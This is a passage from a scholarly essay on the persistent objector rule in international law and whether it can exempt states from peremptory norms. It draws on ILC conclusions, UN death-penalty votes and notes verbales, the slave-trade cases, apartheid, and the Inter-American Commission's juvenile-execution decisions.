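In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the ICJ remarked that custom must have equal force for all and that no state may exclude itself at will, which seems to rule out the persistent objector exemption altogether. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, a method that gives each state the area nearest its own coast. The Court held that equidistance was not a customary rule. It made the remark while contrasting custom with treaties, which may allow reservations.

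Weil noticed that if equidistance had been a customary rule, the Court could apparently have imposed it on West Germany, even though West Germany had expressly opposed it. Supporters of the exemption reply, as Elias noted, that the Court had found no such rule, so anything it said on the point was obiter. But the remarks in *Asylum* and *Fisheries* were obiter too, and supporters can hardly rely heavily on those while dismissing this one for the same reason.

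Defenders of the persistent objector rule have a better argument in the words "at will". A persistent objector must object before the rule forms and keep objecting, so it isn't free to leave whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. On this reading, the Court rejected a right to withdraw from existing custom and did not address early objection. The reading is plausible, and it removes the direct conflict with *Fisheries*. But "equal force for all" is still an odd way to describe law that exempts some states, and the phrase is easier to reconcile with an exception that states tolerate than with a right that follows from the nature of law.

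### A right to leave later

Bradley and Gulati ask why, if consent matters enough to free an early objector, it does not also free a state that changes its mind. They would let states withdraw from at least some customary rules. They point out that many treaties, even very important ones, let states leave. A state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice and the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war on one year's notice. Yet on the orthodox view a state can never withdraw from a customary rule, even though nobody negotiated it and no parliament ratified it.

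Bradley and Gulati's historical example is the immunity of foreign governments from lawsuits. Most states once gave foreign governments almost complete immunity in their courts. From the late nineteenth century some states began to allow suits over commercial dealings, and the United States formally joined them in 1952. Other states did not generally accuse them of breaking the law, which suggests to Bradley and Gulati that governments did not treat the old custom as inescapable. The episode can also be read as a change in the custom itself, which often happens when some states depart from a custom and others go along. A successful departure does not prove that the first state had a right to depart.

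A right of withdrawal would make departures more open, since states would have to announce them. It would also help new states, which could leave rules they had no part in making. But other states may have relied on the rule, and they suffer if one state abandons duties that protect everyone. Treaty partners, by contrast, know the exit terms when they sign. Bradley and Gulati accept that there are arguments for restricting exit in some areas, and suggest that for some rules the law might refuse early objection too. Still, if consent were the basis of custom, their proposed right of withdrawal would follow from it more naturally than the present rule does.

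### A concession to disagreement

Some of the rule's early defenders justified it on grounds other than consent. Humphrey Waldock, an Oxford professor, argued in lectures published in the early 1960s that a custom can form over the opposition of a few states, and that those states are exempt in return. Akehurst later argued that if one state's dissent could block a new rule, there would hardly ever be new rules. If the majority could bind dissenters, custom would become a voting system, and states would never agree on how large a majority was needed or how to weight the votes. Exempting the dissenters avoids both problems. On this account the exemption makes custom easier to create, and Bradley and Gulati think it may even have helped to make international law less consensual.

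Dumberry rejects the compromise. He argues that if the law allows dissent from a rule, the rule is not custom, and there is "no possible middle ground". Yeini replies that this overlooks the special position of the states a rule most affects, whose opposition can stop it from forming. Their position would not be special if every objection stopped a rule from forming. Yeini's reply works if a custom can be general without binding every state, which Dumberry denies. The ILC sides with Yeini on this point and calls the persistent objector an exceptional case.

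The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni made a more political criticism in 2018, arguing that the rule was developed to protect Western capitalist powers after the Cold War began. Yeini answers that the idea goes back to the eighteenth century. This only partly answers Chimni, because Bynkershoek and Vattel let nations leave customs that already bound them. The time limit, which shuts out new states, came later. Bradley and Gulati's history gives Chimni some support. They suggest that Western lawyers first insisted that custom was inescapable partly to bind new and non-Western states, and allowed early objection once those states were numerous enough to threaten the older powers' control over new law.

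Even if Chimni is right about the rule's origins, the rule could still be useful to other states now. Huang valued it as protection against majorities, and observers have counted Mauritania among the objectors. But Green listed eight benefits of the exemption, and one of those Yeini finds most convincing is that it gives powerful states a lawful alternative to breaking rules they strongly oppose. This may well be a good reason to keep the rule, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks the powerful already get too much from international law.

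Lepard (2010), in *The Persistent Objector Exception*, defends the exception without relying on power. He accepts that membership of a global community can oblige a state to follow rules it never agreed to, but he also gives weight to state autonomy and to what he calls "unity in diversity". He argues that if a state thinks an emerging rule so undesirable that it objects repeatedly, respect for its wishes should "often – but not always" outweigh the benefits of binding it.

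This explains the requirement of persistence better than consent does, since repeated objection is evidence of how much the state cares. It explains the time limit less well, because a state that objects late, or did not exist earlier, may care just as much. The time limit probably has a more practical purpose, since other states need to know whom the rule binds.

### What follows for peremptory norms

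If the exemption followed from the principle that international law binds states only by their consent, it would be hard to explain why the exemption doesn't cover peremptory norms. Binding an objecting state to a ban on torture would contradict that principle. If the exemption is instead a concession to disagreement, it can have limits without contradiction, and Lepard's "not always" already allows for them.

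In 2018, Šturma, a Czech member of the International Law Commission, was willing to accept persistent objection to ordinary custom, but said that if lawyers took the rule seriously for peremptory norms, such norms would be "virtually impossible".

Respect for diversity matters most where states disagree deeply about values, and peremptory norms are supposed to protect the most fundamental values. Anyone who defends the limit therefore has to explain why respect for a state's disagreement is enough to excuse it from a rule about fishing zones but not from the ban on slavery.

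## What happens to an objection when a norm becomes peremptory

In 2018 the International Law Commission (ILC) left open whether a state can persistently object to a peremptory norm. In Conclusion 14(3), the ILC (2022) answered that the "persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms of general international law". This was unsurprising, because the ILC had already called such an objection "inconceivable" in 2007.

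The sentence is easy to apply to a state that starts objecting to the ban on slavery today, because that state would be too late even under the ordinary rules. It is harder to apply to a state that objected in time and gained an exemption before the rule became peremptory.

### How an exemption ends

Peremptory norms usually begin as ordinary custom, so an objector may have had a valid exemption for decades. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a customary rule can form despite objections from one or a few states, which are exempt for as long as they keep objecting. But once states as a whole accept the rule as one that allows no derogation and that only another peremptory norm can change, "the effect of the persistent objection falls away".

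A persistent objector loses its exemption when other states come to regard the rule as peremptory, even if the objector has protested every year. Normally an objector loses its exemption only through its own words or conduct, as Mauritania did when it passed a law against female genital mutilation.

Some scholars had asked whether a peremptory norm can emerge while a state persistently objects to it. The ILC replied that it can, because objection by a few states does not stop a customary rule from forming, and that rule can later become peremptory. This is sound, but it shows only that the norm can emerge. To show that the norm also binds the objector, the ILC relied on two characteristics of peremptory norms, their universal application and their superiority to other rules. The appeal to universal application comes close to assuming the answer, since anyone who thinks objectors are exempt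 will deny that these norms apply to everyone. Superiority is a better reason, because if the persistent objector rule is ordinary custom, it should give way to a higher norm.

The ILC did not discuss the legal status of an objector's conduct while it was exempt, but its treatment of treaties suggests an answer. When a new peremptory norm conflicts with an older treaty, the treaty ends, but its earlier operation remains valid. Rights and situations that the parties created under it survive unless keeping them would breach the new norm. If the same reasoning applies to objectors, a state's earlier conduct remains lawful, but the state must stop acting that way once the norm becomes peremptory.

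### Three objectors or forty-five

Suppose custom comes to forbid medical experiments on prisoners without their consent. Three of the United Nations' 193 member states object from the start and keep objecting, while the other 190 follow the rule and regard it as law. The rule exists, but nobody can invoke it against the three objectors.

Twenty years later, the 190 states have also come to believe that no two states may agree to set the rule aside, for example by a treaty under which one sends its prisoners to the other's laboratories. The 190 make up more than 98 percent of states and come from every region and legal tradition. The norm is now peremptory on any reading of the ILC's test, which requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority". The three objectors therefore lose their exemption, even if they are still objecting.

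Now suppose that 45 states object, including some from every region. That leaves 148, or about 77 percent. The rule might still become custom, which doesn't require unanimity, although a court could well decide that there is too much opposition for any rule to exist. If the rule does form, the 45 are exempt from it. Even if all 148 come to believe that states cannot contract out of it, they may not be a large enough majority to make it peremptory. In that case, it remains ordinary custom and the 45 keep their exemption.

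The International Law Commission ended its discussion of objectors by accepting that objections from several states may be too few to prevent a customary rule from forming but enough to prevent it from becoming peremptory. This is the case if the objections show that states as a whole do not accept it as a rule that allows no derogation.

Exempting oneself from a rule therefore differs from blocking its peremptory status. A state can win an exemption alone, but it must object in time, openly and persistently, and no other state benefits. Blocking peremptory status requires enough states to act together, and it benefits every state, including those that supported the norm, because any two of them can still agree to depart from the rule.

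Blocking a norm from becoming peremptory also requires less of each state than winning an exemption as a persistent objector. A government that accepts the ban on experiments but insists that states may contract out of it is not a persistent objector to the ban, yet it does not count toward the majority needed to make the ban peremptory. Neither does a government that genuinely opposes the ban but started objecting too late to win an exemption.

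The objectors' location matters as well as their number. If most of the 45 were African, the majority would exclude most of Africa and would hardly be representative. If the 45 are spread thinly, supporters probably outnumber objectors in every region, so the objectors can rely only on their number. A supporter of the norm could reasonably argue that 148 states, with a majority in each region, are enough.

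The ILC refuses to say where the line falls between 3 and 45. One reason not to fix a number is that states rarely vote on whether a norm allows derogation. The evidence comes instead from public statements, legislation, court decisions, diplomatic letters, treaties and UN resolutions. For treaties and resolutions, the ILC also considers reservations, abstentions and explanations of votes. Many states will have said nothing on the point, so a fixed threshold of, say, 150 would need a further rule for counting silent states.

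Because no number is set, a government that can no longer claim an exemption from a peremptory norm can still deny that the norm is peremptory, and this will often be its best argument.

### The notes on the death penalty

For years, groups of states have jointly objected to any international ban on the death penalty. Since 2007 the General Assembly has repeatedly adopted resolutions calling for a moratorium on executions, with a view to abolition, and opponents have responded with joint letters to the Secretary-General. In the *Note verbale dated 13 September 2019 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (United Nations, 2019), thirty states recorded their "persistent objection" to any attempt to impose a moratorium or abolition contrary to existing international law.

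The signatories seem to have drafted the note with the persistent objector rule in mind. They named themselves, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text, and listed sixteen earlier statements going back to 1997. But their main argument was that no rule against the death penalty exists. They cited divided votes in the General Assembly and Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows countries that have not abolished the death penalty to impose it for "the most serious crimes". They also argued that punishment is a matter for each state's criminal justice system and that no state has the right to impose its standpoint on others.

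A similar letter, the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 16 April 2013 from the Permanent Mission of Egypt*, had 47 signatories. Seventeen of them did not sign in 2019, and no new state joined.

| Region | Signed in 2013 and 2019 | Signed in 2013 but not in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | Bahrain, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates, Yemen | None |
| Africa | Botswana, Chad, Egypt, Ethiopia, Libya, Nigeria, Sudan, Zimbabwe | Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Eswatini, Mauritania, Somalia, Uganda |
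| Rest of Asia and the Pacific | Bangladesh, Brunei, China, North Korea, Pakistan, Papua New Guinea, Singapore | Afghanistan, India, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Solomon Islands, Tonga |
| Caribbean and South America | Grenada, Jamaica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago |

The decline doesn't prove that seventeen governments changed their legal position. India did not sign in 2019 but still votes against the resolutions. But a state that stops signing makes it harder to prove that it has objected persistently, unless it objects in some other way.

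The votes have moved in the same direction, though more slowly. In 2007 the Assembly adopted its first moratorium resolution by 104 votes to 54, with 29 abstentions. By December 2024 the vote was 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Moratorium on the use of the death penalty* (2024).

In the latest vote on a death penalty moratorium, on 13 November 2026, 133 states voted in favour and 33 against, with 16 abstentions. The New Indian Express' *India votes against UNGA resolution calling for global moratorium on death penalty* (2026) reported it as a vote of the Assembly. The vote was probably in the Third Committee, where all member states consider human rights resolutions before the Assembly takes its final vote. That committee voted on a resolution about extrajudicial executions the same day, according to *UNGA81* (2026) by the campaign group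 International Service for Human Rights.

The 33 opponents and 16 abstainers together come close to the 45 objectors in the invented example. But any of the 133 governments that voted in favour could still think that executions are lawful. The resolution calls on states to stop executions without declaring that the law already obliges them to, and it reaffirms every country's right to set its own penalties in accordance with international law.

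So the opponents do not yet need an exemption. If a customary ban did form, states that had kept objecting could claim to be exempt. Whether the ban could then become peremptory would depend on how many objectors remained and which states they were. The opponents in November included China, India and the United States, the three most populous countries, along with much of the Middle East. The ILC's test counts states, not people, but a majority would be hard to call representative if it lacked most of a region with its own legal traditions.

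### When an existing norm grows

An existing peremptory norm could also come to prohibit the death penalty, without a new rule. In a report issued in April (United Nations, 2026), a UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, concluded that capital punishment cannot be reconciled with the absolute prohibition of torture. The conclusion does not bind states. But if states as a whole came to share it, executions would breach a norm that is already peremptory, and an objection to a separate ban on the death penalty would make no difference.

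When states debated the ILC's conclusions in October 2022, Argentina's representative noted that the persistent objector rule did not apply to peremptory norms, but argued that a state's position on a norm's interpretation and scope must still have legal effects (United Nations, *Summary record of the 25th meeting*, 2022). On this view, a state could accept that it may not torture anyone but still dispute that a lawful execution is torture.

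A state that accepts a peremptory norm seems to have some basis for objecting to a particular reading of it. States make peremptory norms by accepting them, and a state that accepted a ban on torture did not necessarily accept every later reading of that ban. The ILC did not define the scope of its eight example norms, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. But if each state could settle a norm's scope for itself, it could exempt itself from the ban on torture by classifying its police's methods as interrogation. A state's interpretation should probably count as evidence of what states as a whole have accepted, without entitling that state to its own version of the norm.

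### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers have objected at an even earlier stage, before anyone could plausibly claim that a customary rule existed. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing or using the weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France declared the same day that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty reflected custom or contributed to its development. India and Pakistan issued similar statements that summer. In October 2018, China and Russia took the same position in a joint statement with the three Western powers.

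Like the opponents of the moratorium, these states deny that a rule exists and do not ask for an exemption from one. But they also deny that the treaty can help to create one. If a customary ban formed anyway, their statements would be good evidence that they objected early, but they would then have to keep objecting.

It is less clear whether the states with nuclear weapons could block a norm from becoming peremptory. There are nine of them, under five percent of the UN's membership. By number alone, they are closer to the three states in the invented example than to the 45. For ordinary custom they have an additional argument, because the practice of the states most affected by a rule counts for more. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ found that continuing reliance on deterrence was holding back a customary ban on using the weapons, even though many states wanted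 one.

The International Law Commission's test for peremptory status requires a majority that crosses regions, legal systems and cultures, and it gives specially affected states no particular role. The nine nuclear powers might therefore be unable to block a peremptory ban on nuclear weapons by themselves. But a peremptory norm must first be a norm of general international law, and if the nuclear powers can stop the customary rule from forming, there is normally nothing to become peremptory. Their allies also add to the opposition, because NATO's members have jointly rejected the treaty and any contribution it might make to custom. In practice, the nuclear powers are in a much stronger position than three ordinary objectors would be.

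### What governments said about the exclusion

The International Law Commission cited statements from UN debates to show that states agree with Conclusion 14(3). Iceland, speaking for the five Nordic countries in 2016, said that the notion of a persistent objector was "not compatible with the concept of jus cogens". Mexico and South Africa said in the same year that there could be no persistent objection to such norms, and Chile, El Salvador and Slovenia took the same view. Spain regretted in 2018 that the Commission's text on custom did not say so expressly. Greece doubted that the persistent objector rule applied even to the broader category of general principles of international law.

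The ILC's list covers fifteen states if one counts the Nordic countries separately. The statements vary in strength. In 2018, Brazil and Cyprus merely welcomed the clause that left the question open, which does not commit them to either answer. Cyprus went further in October 2022, arguing that the persistent objector rule should not apply because peremptory norms are superior to other rules.

Iran's statement is the most interesting because Iran also signed the death penalty notes. It told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2013 that the persistent objector "had no place in the formation of jus cogens". The two positions are consistent if Iran meant only that an objector cannot escape a peremptory norm, since Iran denies that any such norm forbids the death penalty. But if Iran meant that objections are irrelevant while a norm is becoming peremptory, it gave up an argument it might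 later need to stop a ban on the death penalty from becoming peremptory.

The United Kingdom defended that argument in 2022. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Tackle Identification, Application of Peremptory Norms-Jus Cogens Concept* reported its view that objections to a customary rule, made while the rule is forming, are relevant to whether the international community has accepted it as peremptory. This is compatible with the exclusion, and the ILC made almost the same point in its commentary. The British statement mainly changes the order of the questions. Before asking whether a peremptory norm binds an objector, one has to ask whether the objections show that the norm is not peremptory at all. (Armenia, which traced these norms to moral law and not to state practice, disliked the whole method.)

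Fifteen states are far short of a very large majority of 193, and the ILC did not claim otherwise. The case for the exclusion is stronger than that number suggests, because the statements come from several regions and the ILC cited no government that claimed the opposite. Still, most of the evidence is what governments say about objectors in general, when they have nothing to lose by saying it. It would be stronger evidence if a state with a real objection accepted that its exemption had ended.

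### France and the whole category

A state might also object to the very idea of peremptory norms. France came closest to doing so in 1969, when it cast the only vote against the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, mainly because of Article 53. It thought the article was too vague and feared that states would use it to challenge treaties they no longer liked. France never joined the Convention, so Article 53 does not bind it as a treaty provision.

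France objected to the idea of a special class of norms that states cannot set aside by agreement. It did not claim a right to commit genocide or torture, and a government can accept that custom forbids both while denying that the special class exists. Even if such an objection worked, France would gain very little from it. An agreement to set a norm aside needs at least two states, and any partner that accepted the special class would still lack the power to make the agreement. The objection also would not make France a persistent objector to the individual prohibitions, because France would have had to object to each prohibition while that prohibition was forming.

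By 2022 France was no longer arguing against the category of peremptory norms. The United Nations recorded that France's representative reserved its position on the wording of Conclusion 14, but the objection was technical and did not concern the exclusion of persistent objectors. The ILC had written that a customary rule does not come into existence if it would conflict with a peremptory norm, and France replied that there can be no conflict with a rule that does not exist. France's criticism of the ILC's list of examples also suggests that it accepted that some norms are peremptory, because it objected partly to the omission of the prohibition of the threat or use of force, which the ILC had already called peremptory.

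France would therefore have trouble meeting the conditions for persistent objection today, since it now argues about how to identify peremptory norms and what follows from them. Türkiye has a better claim to consistency. In the same debate, it recalled that jus cogens was one of the reasons it had never joined the Vienna Convention. It had feared from the beginning that each state would interpret the concept to suit itself, and it had objected to ranking some norms above others because it thought this was possible only in a national legal system with the authority to create such a hierarchy.

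Under the ILC's reasoning, Türkiye has no exemption, because peremptory norms apply universally and override the persistent objector rule. This will not persuade a government that denies such norms exist. A better reply is that states as a whole can accept the category despite one or two dissenters, just as they can accept a particular norm. Türkiye can answer that this reply also assumes the majority has the power it claims. The disagreement probably matters less in practice than in theory, because a state that rejects the category but accepts the bans on genocide and torture as custom still has to obey them.

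### No endorsement and no ruling

In December 2022 the General Assembly put off a decision on the ILC's conclusions. The exclusion of persistent objectors does not seem to have been the main obstacle. According to the UN's record of the October debate, Japan was concerned that the ILC had not based its list of examples on enough evidence. France objected that a state might use the conclusions to refuse to carry out a binding Security Council resolution, and it thought the ILC had finished too soon. Türkiye considered the whole topic immature. The delay is therefore weak evidence against Conclusion 14(3), but it leaves the conclusion without the Assembly's endorsement, which would have helped show what states in general believe.

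The ICJ appears never to have ruled on a state's claim to be a persistent objector to a peremptory norm. The Court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it held in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Rwanda* (2006) that a norm's peremptory character does not remove this requirement. A state that rejected the ban on torture could therefore refuse to appear before the Court. Governments accused of torture or genocide also generally deny the facts rather than claim to be exempt.

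The International Law Commission therefore had to rely on other courts. It cited a Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruling that peremptory norms bind "all subjects of international law" and a statement by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that they bind all states. Both imply that persistent objectors are bound too. The only decision it cited as a direct response to an argument about persistent objection was *Domingues v. United States*, which came from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which is not a court.

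## Three tests: the slave trade, apartheid and the execution of juveniles

Since the ICJ has not ruled on an objection to a peremptory norm, lawyers argue from similar disputes. Their usual examples are the slave trade, apartheid and the death penalty for crimes committed in childhood. In each, at least one government kept resisting a ban that many others had come to support.

### The *Le Louis* and the *Antelope*

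Courts dealt with the slave trade long before anyone spoke of peremptory norms. Britain outlawed its own trade in 1807 and then tried to stop other countries' traders. According to the law report of *Le Louis*, a High Court of Admiralty case, a French ship of that name left Martinique for the African coast in January 1816. In March a British cutter captured it off what is now Liberia, where it was allegedly about to take twelve slaves on board. The French crew fought back and, the captors said, killed eight of the cutter's men. A British court in Sierra Leone upheld the capture, and the French owners appealed to London.

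The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the trade, and cited a treaty with Britain from November 1815. They also relied on *The Amedie* (1810), in which Sir William Grant had treated the slave trade as illegal on its face and required slave traders who wanted their property back to prove that their own country's law allowed the trade.

The judge, Sir William Scott, opposed the slave trade and said so in court, according to *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817*, a history of the trial by the research project Securing Europe. Scott nevertheless ruled for the French owners. He held that in peacetime a navy may not search foreign ships unless they are pirates or a treaty allows it, and France had refused to give Britain that right. Slave traders were not pirates, because they did not attack ships and coasts indiscriminately.

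The law of nations did not forbid their trade either. The American jurist James Kent summarised Scott's reasoning in *Commentaries* (1826). The trade would be an international crime only if all civilised states treated it as one in practice or agreed to a general convention, and Spain and Portugal still carried it on. In Scott's view, no nation had a right to liberate Africa by trampling on the independence of other states.

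The US Supreme Court came to the same conclusion in *The Antelope* (1825). Privateers from Baltimore had seized roughly 280 Africans from American, Spanish and Portuguese ships, and a US revenue cutter brought them into Savannah, where Spain and Portugal claimed most of them as their subjects' property. Chief Justice John Marshall conceded in his opinion that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, but said that a judge, unlike a moralist, had to apply the rules that nations had accepted.

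Marshall started from the equality of nations. "Russia and Geneva have equal rights," he wrote, so neither can make law for the other. He reasoned that all nations had once accepted a right to trade in slaves, and each could lose that right only by its own consent. The trade therefore remained lawful for the subjects of any government that had not forbidden it. By Kent's dates, Spain's ban on buying slaves along the African coast took effect on 31 May 1820, about ten weeks after the privateers captured the *Antelope*.

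The captives fared better than the legal theory would suggest. According to a *Harvard Law Review* note, *International Norms and Politics in the Marshall Court's Slave Trade Cases*, a lower court had allotted 166 of the Africans to Spain and 130 to Portugal, before deductions for those who had died. The Supreme Court cut Spain's share to 93 and rejected Portugal's claim because no Portuguese owner had come forward in five years. The US government eventually freed the others and sent them to Liberia.

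Justice Joseph Story had taken the opposite view of the law three years earlier in *La Jeune Eugenie* (1822), where he held that the slave trade violated the law of nations even where a country had not expressly banned it. He still handed the ship to the French king. He thought that a nation could break the law of nations without any other nation having the right to enforce it.

### Free until it consents

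Some writers treat *Le Louis* and *The Antelope* as early examples of persistent objection. Yeini reads *Le Louis* as holding that a ban did not apply to France because France had rejected it. Yeini finds the rationale of the persistent objector rule in *The Antelope* too, but calls the case an imperfect example because Marshall asked whether states had accepted a ban, not whether they had objected to one.

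Today a customary rule binds a state unless it objects. For Scott and Marshall, there was no general rule against the slave trade, so a state that said nothing was not bound. *The Amedie* is arguably the closer precedent, because Grant presumed that the trade was illegal and put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed otherwise, as the modern rule does with objectors.

France is also a poor example of a persistent objector. According to Kent, it agreed in an 1814 treaty that the slave trade was repugnant to natural justice, and it promised to end its own trade within five years. It firmly refused to let the British navy search its ships, but a state could object to that method of enforcement while accepting the ban.

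A modern court would probably also have found no customary ban in 1817, because several of the states with the most at stake were still trading. By 1825 it could well have found one, at least north of the equator, where Kent wrote that no European state's flag could legally cover the trade from 1821. The court would then have asked whether any state still trading had objected in time. Marshall never reached that question. He considered only the consent of governments, not that of the people being traded, and he thought one nation's refusal was enough to keep the trade lawful for its own subjects.

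Britain made most of its progress by getting that consent. *Securing Europe* credits *Le Louis* with turning British diplomats away from the claim that slave trading was piracy and towards detailed treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez, 2008) reports that the international courts set up by such treaties heard more than 600 cases between 1817 and 1871 and freed almost 80,000 people. At their busiest, they may have dealt with one in five or six ships in the transatlantic trade. Law based on consent could therefore do a good deal against the slave trade, but it took decades, and most of the ships never came before these courts.

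### South Africa and Rhodesia

Apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white rule, is the standard example of a failed objection. In *Persistent Objector Teflon?*, Green reports the widespread view that South Africa and Rhodesia repeatedly objected to the emerging ban but were not entitled to go on discriminating. On this view, the peremptory norm overrode their objections.

South Africa's objections do not fit the modern persistent objector rule very well. Its main defence at the United Nations was that its treatment of its own population was a domestic matter, which Article 2(7) of the UN Charter placed outside the organisation's authority. When Ethiopia and Liberia took it to the ICJ over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, it also denied that international law contained any general norm against racial distinctions. The first argument is about who may interfere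 and the second is that no rule exists, so a government can make both without claiming to be exempt from a rule that binds everyone else. In 1966 the ICJ dismissed the case without deciding whether such a norm existed, on the ground that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest of their own in it.

Rhodesia is an even weaker example. Its white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965, but no state ever recognised it, and Britain remained the legal sovereign. Only a state can be a persistent objector, so most governments would have said that Rhodesia could not be one.

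Other states responded with condemnation and then sanctions. The UN Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions on Rhodesia in 1966 and a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. Between those dates, the General Assembly adopted a convention that declared apartheid a crime against humanity. Governments plainly did not think South Africa's protests had made its policy lawful.

Their reaction is good evidence that the objection had no legal force, but it does not show why. One possible reason is that the ban was peremptory. Another is that South Africa had joined the United Nations in 1945, and the Charter commits members to promote human rights without distinction as to race. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the ICJ called South Africa's imposition of racial distinctions there a "flagrant violation" of the Charter's purposes and principles. A state cannot avoid a treaty obligation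 by objecting to a customary rule. South Africa may therefore have been in breach of the Charter even if its objection to the customary rule was valid and the rule was not peremptory.

Other governments outvoted South Africa and put it under pressure, and they would probably have done so whatever lawyers thought of its objection. Governments impose sanctions for political reasons, and Rhodesia's white government fell after years of guerrilla war. The objectors lost when minority rule ended in both countries, but they may still have had a legal right that nobody respected. The legal evidence is what other governments said about the law, and they had little reason to discuss persistent objection because South Africa relied mainly on other arguments.

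Green thinks it more notable that no state has ever managed to maintain an objection to a peremptory norm. That record is impressive, but it is partly a result of the test for peremptory status, which a norm can hardly pass until most objectors have dropped their objections.

### *Roach and Pinkerton*

According to Green, the United States is the only state to have claimed in international proceedings that it was a persistent objector to a human rights norm. It first did so in *Roach and Pinkerton*, which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights decided in 1987. The Commission hears complaints about human rights in the Americas.

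James Terry Roach and Jay Pinkerton were sentenced to death in the United States for crimes they committed before they turned 18, and both were executed before the proceedings on their petition ended. The petition relied on the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, read in light of customary law. The US government replied that if customary law forbade such executions, the United States had persistently objected to that rule.

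In its decision, *Resolution Nº 3/87* (1987), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reasoned in an odd way. As Green explains it, the Commission first accepted that such a custom would not bind the United States, because it had objected. It then found that a norm against executing juveniles did exist and was peremptory, which on the usual view would make the objection irrelevant. Finally, it decided that this norm did not yet set the age limit at 18, although a norm to that effect was emerging, so the executions did not breach the peremptory norm. The Commission did find that the United States had violated other parts of the Declaration.

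Green concludes that the case supports the limit on persistent objection only in the abstract, because the objection made no difference to the result. The norm's peremptory status is also doubtful, because the Commission described it as one that the member states of the Organization of American States recognised, and the International Law Commission later took the view that a single region cannot create a peremptory norm.

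The dispute was only about the missing age limit. The United States disagreed about whether a 17-year-old offender counted as a child, but it did not claim a right to execute children in general. A peremptory norm against executing "children" could not settle that disagreement until states agreed on who was a child.

### *Domingues*

Fifteen years after *Roach and Pinkerton*, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that states had agreed not to execute people for crimes committed before they turned 18. The case concerned Michael Domingues, whom a Nevada court sentenced to death for killing two people when he was 16. The United States again claimed to be a persistent objector, at least to a limit of 18 rather than 16. In later submissions, which the Commission records, it also pointed out that the Commission had found no customary limit of 18 in *Roach and Pinkerton*. It argued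 that the evidence gathered since then proved neither a customary norm nor a peremptory one.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights rejected this in October 2002. Its *Report Nº 62/02* found that the death sentence breached a peremptory norm and that carrying it out would be a "grave and irreparable violation" of the right to life. It also found that States could not depart from the norm "whether by treaty or by the objection of a State, persistent or otherwise".

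This is as clear a statement of the limit as any international body has made in a real dispute. As evidence that the norm was peremptory, the Commission relied on the fact that nearly every state had rejected the practice by changing its own laws and by joining treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. It also noted that some of these treaties made the ban non-derogable, that support for the ban crossed political and ideological lines, and that other states had condemned attempts to weaken it.

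All this strongly supports a customary ban, whose existence Green regards as almost beyond dispute, but it is weaker evidence that the ban is peremptory. When a human rights treaty makes a right non-derogable, a government may not suspend that right in an emergency. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, by contrast, concerns whether states may agree among themselves to set a norm aside. A government could hold that no emergency justifies executing a juvenile offender without having any view on that question. Green thinks it highly unlikely that states as a whole had accepted the ban as peremptory.

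In the Commission's defence, the ICJ's finding on torture in *Belgium v. Senegal* did not separate the two questions either. But hardly any government openly defends torture, whereas the government before the Commission openly defended the practice at issue and disputed the norm's status. The Commission therefore needed to argue the point, and its argument was short.

Green thinks the Commission had a simpler way to reach the same result. The Commission observed, as an aside, that the United States had itself accepted the standard in several ways, by setting 18 as the minimum age for the federal death penalty and by ratifying the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime, without a reservation about the age limit. If the United States had been inconsistent, it was never a persistent objector, and the Commission did not need to decide whether the norm was peremptory.

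That alternative is less secure than Green suggests, at least on Yeini's view of consistency. The United States claimed only that it was free to execute juvenile offenders, so it did not contradict itself by declining to do so in federal cases or by accepting an age limit for civilians in wartime. It had also attached a reservation to the International Covenant in 1992 to keep its right to execute people for crimes they committed under 18. Its record was mixed, and a careful tribunal could have ruled either way. But with that approach, the Commission would have been arguing about facts, and a mistake would have affected only the United States.

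### What *Roper* settled

In May 2002, while the Domingues case was pending, Texas executed Napoleon Beazley for a murder he committed at 17. His petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had relied on the same peremptory norm, and the Commission had adopted precautionary measures in his case. Executing juvenile offenders remained lawful in the United States until March 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *Roper v. Simmons* that it was cruel and unusual punishment under the US Constitution.

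Green reports that some writers see *Roper* as a likely result of *Domingues*, and so as proof that persistent objection to a peremptory norm does not work. The evidence for this is weak. The Court based its decision on the Constitution and relied mainly on trends within the United States. It discussed foreign law and the treaties against the practice, but said that world opinion confirmed its conclusion and did not control it. The Commission's decision may have helped the campaign against juvenile executions, but that does not show that the United States ended the practice because a peremptory norm required it to.

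*Roper* ended the dispute before anyone could test the limit further. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights recorded in its 2005 annual report that the United States had fully complied with its recommendation on Domingues, which included commuting the sentence. A state has little basis for objecting to an international ban on a practice that its own constitutional law forbids, so the United States would probably have lost any exemption under the ordinary rules too.

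Other states' views of the executions before 2005 are more useful evidence. Green notes that these states generally considered the executions a breach of international law, not the lawful conduct of an exempt objector. As with apartheid, though, they could have thought so either because the norm was peremptory or because they considered the American objection defective.

### A duty to consult

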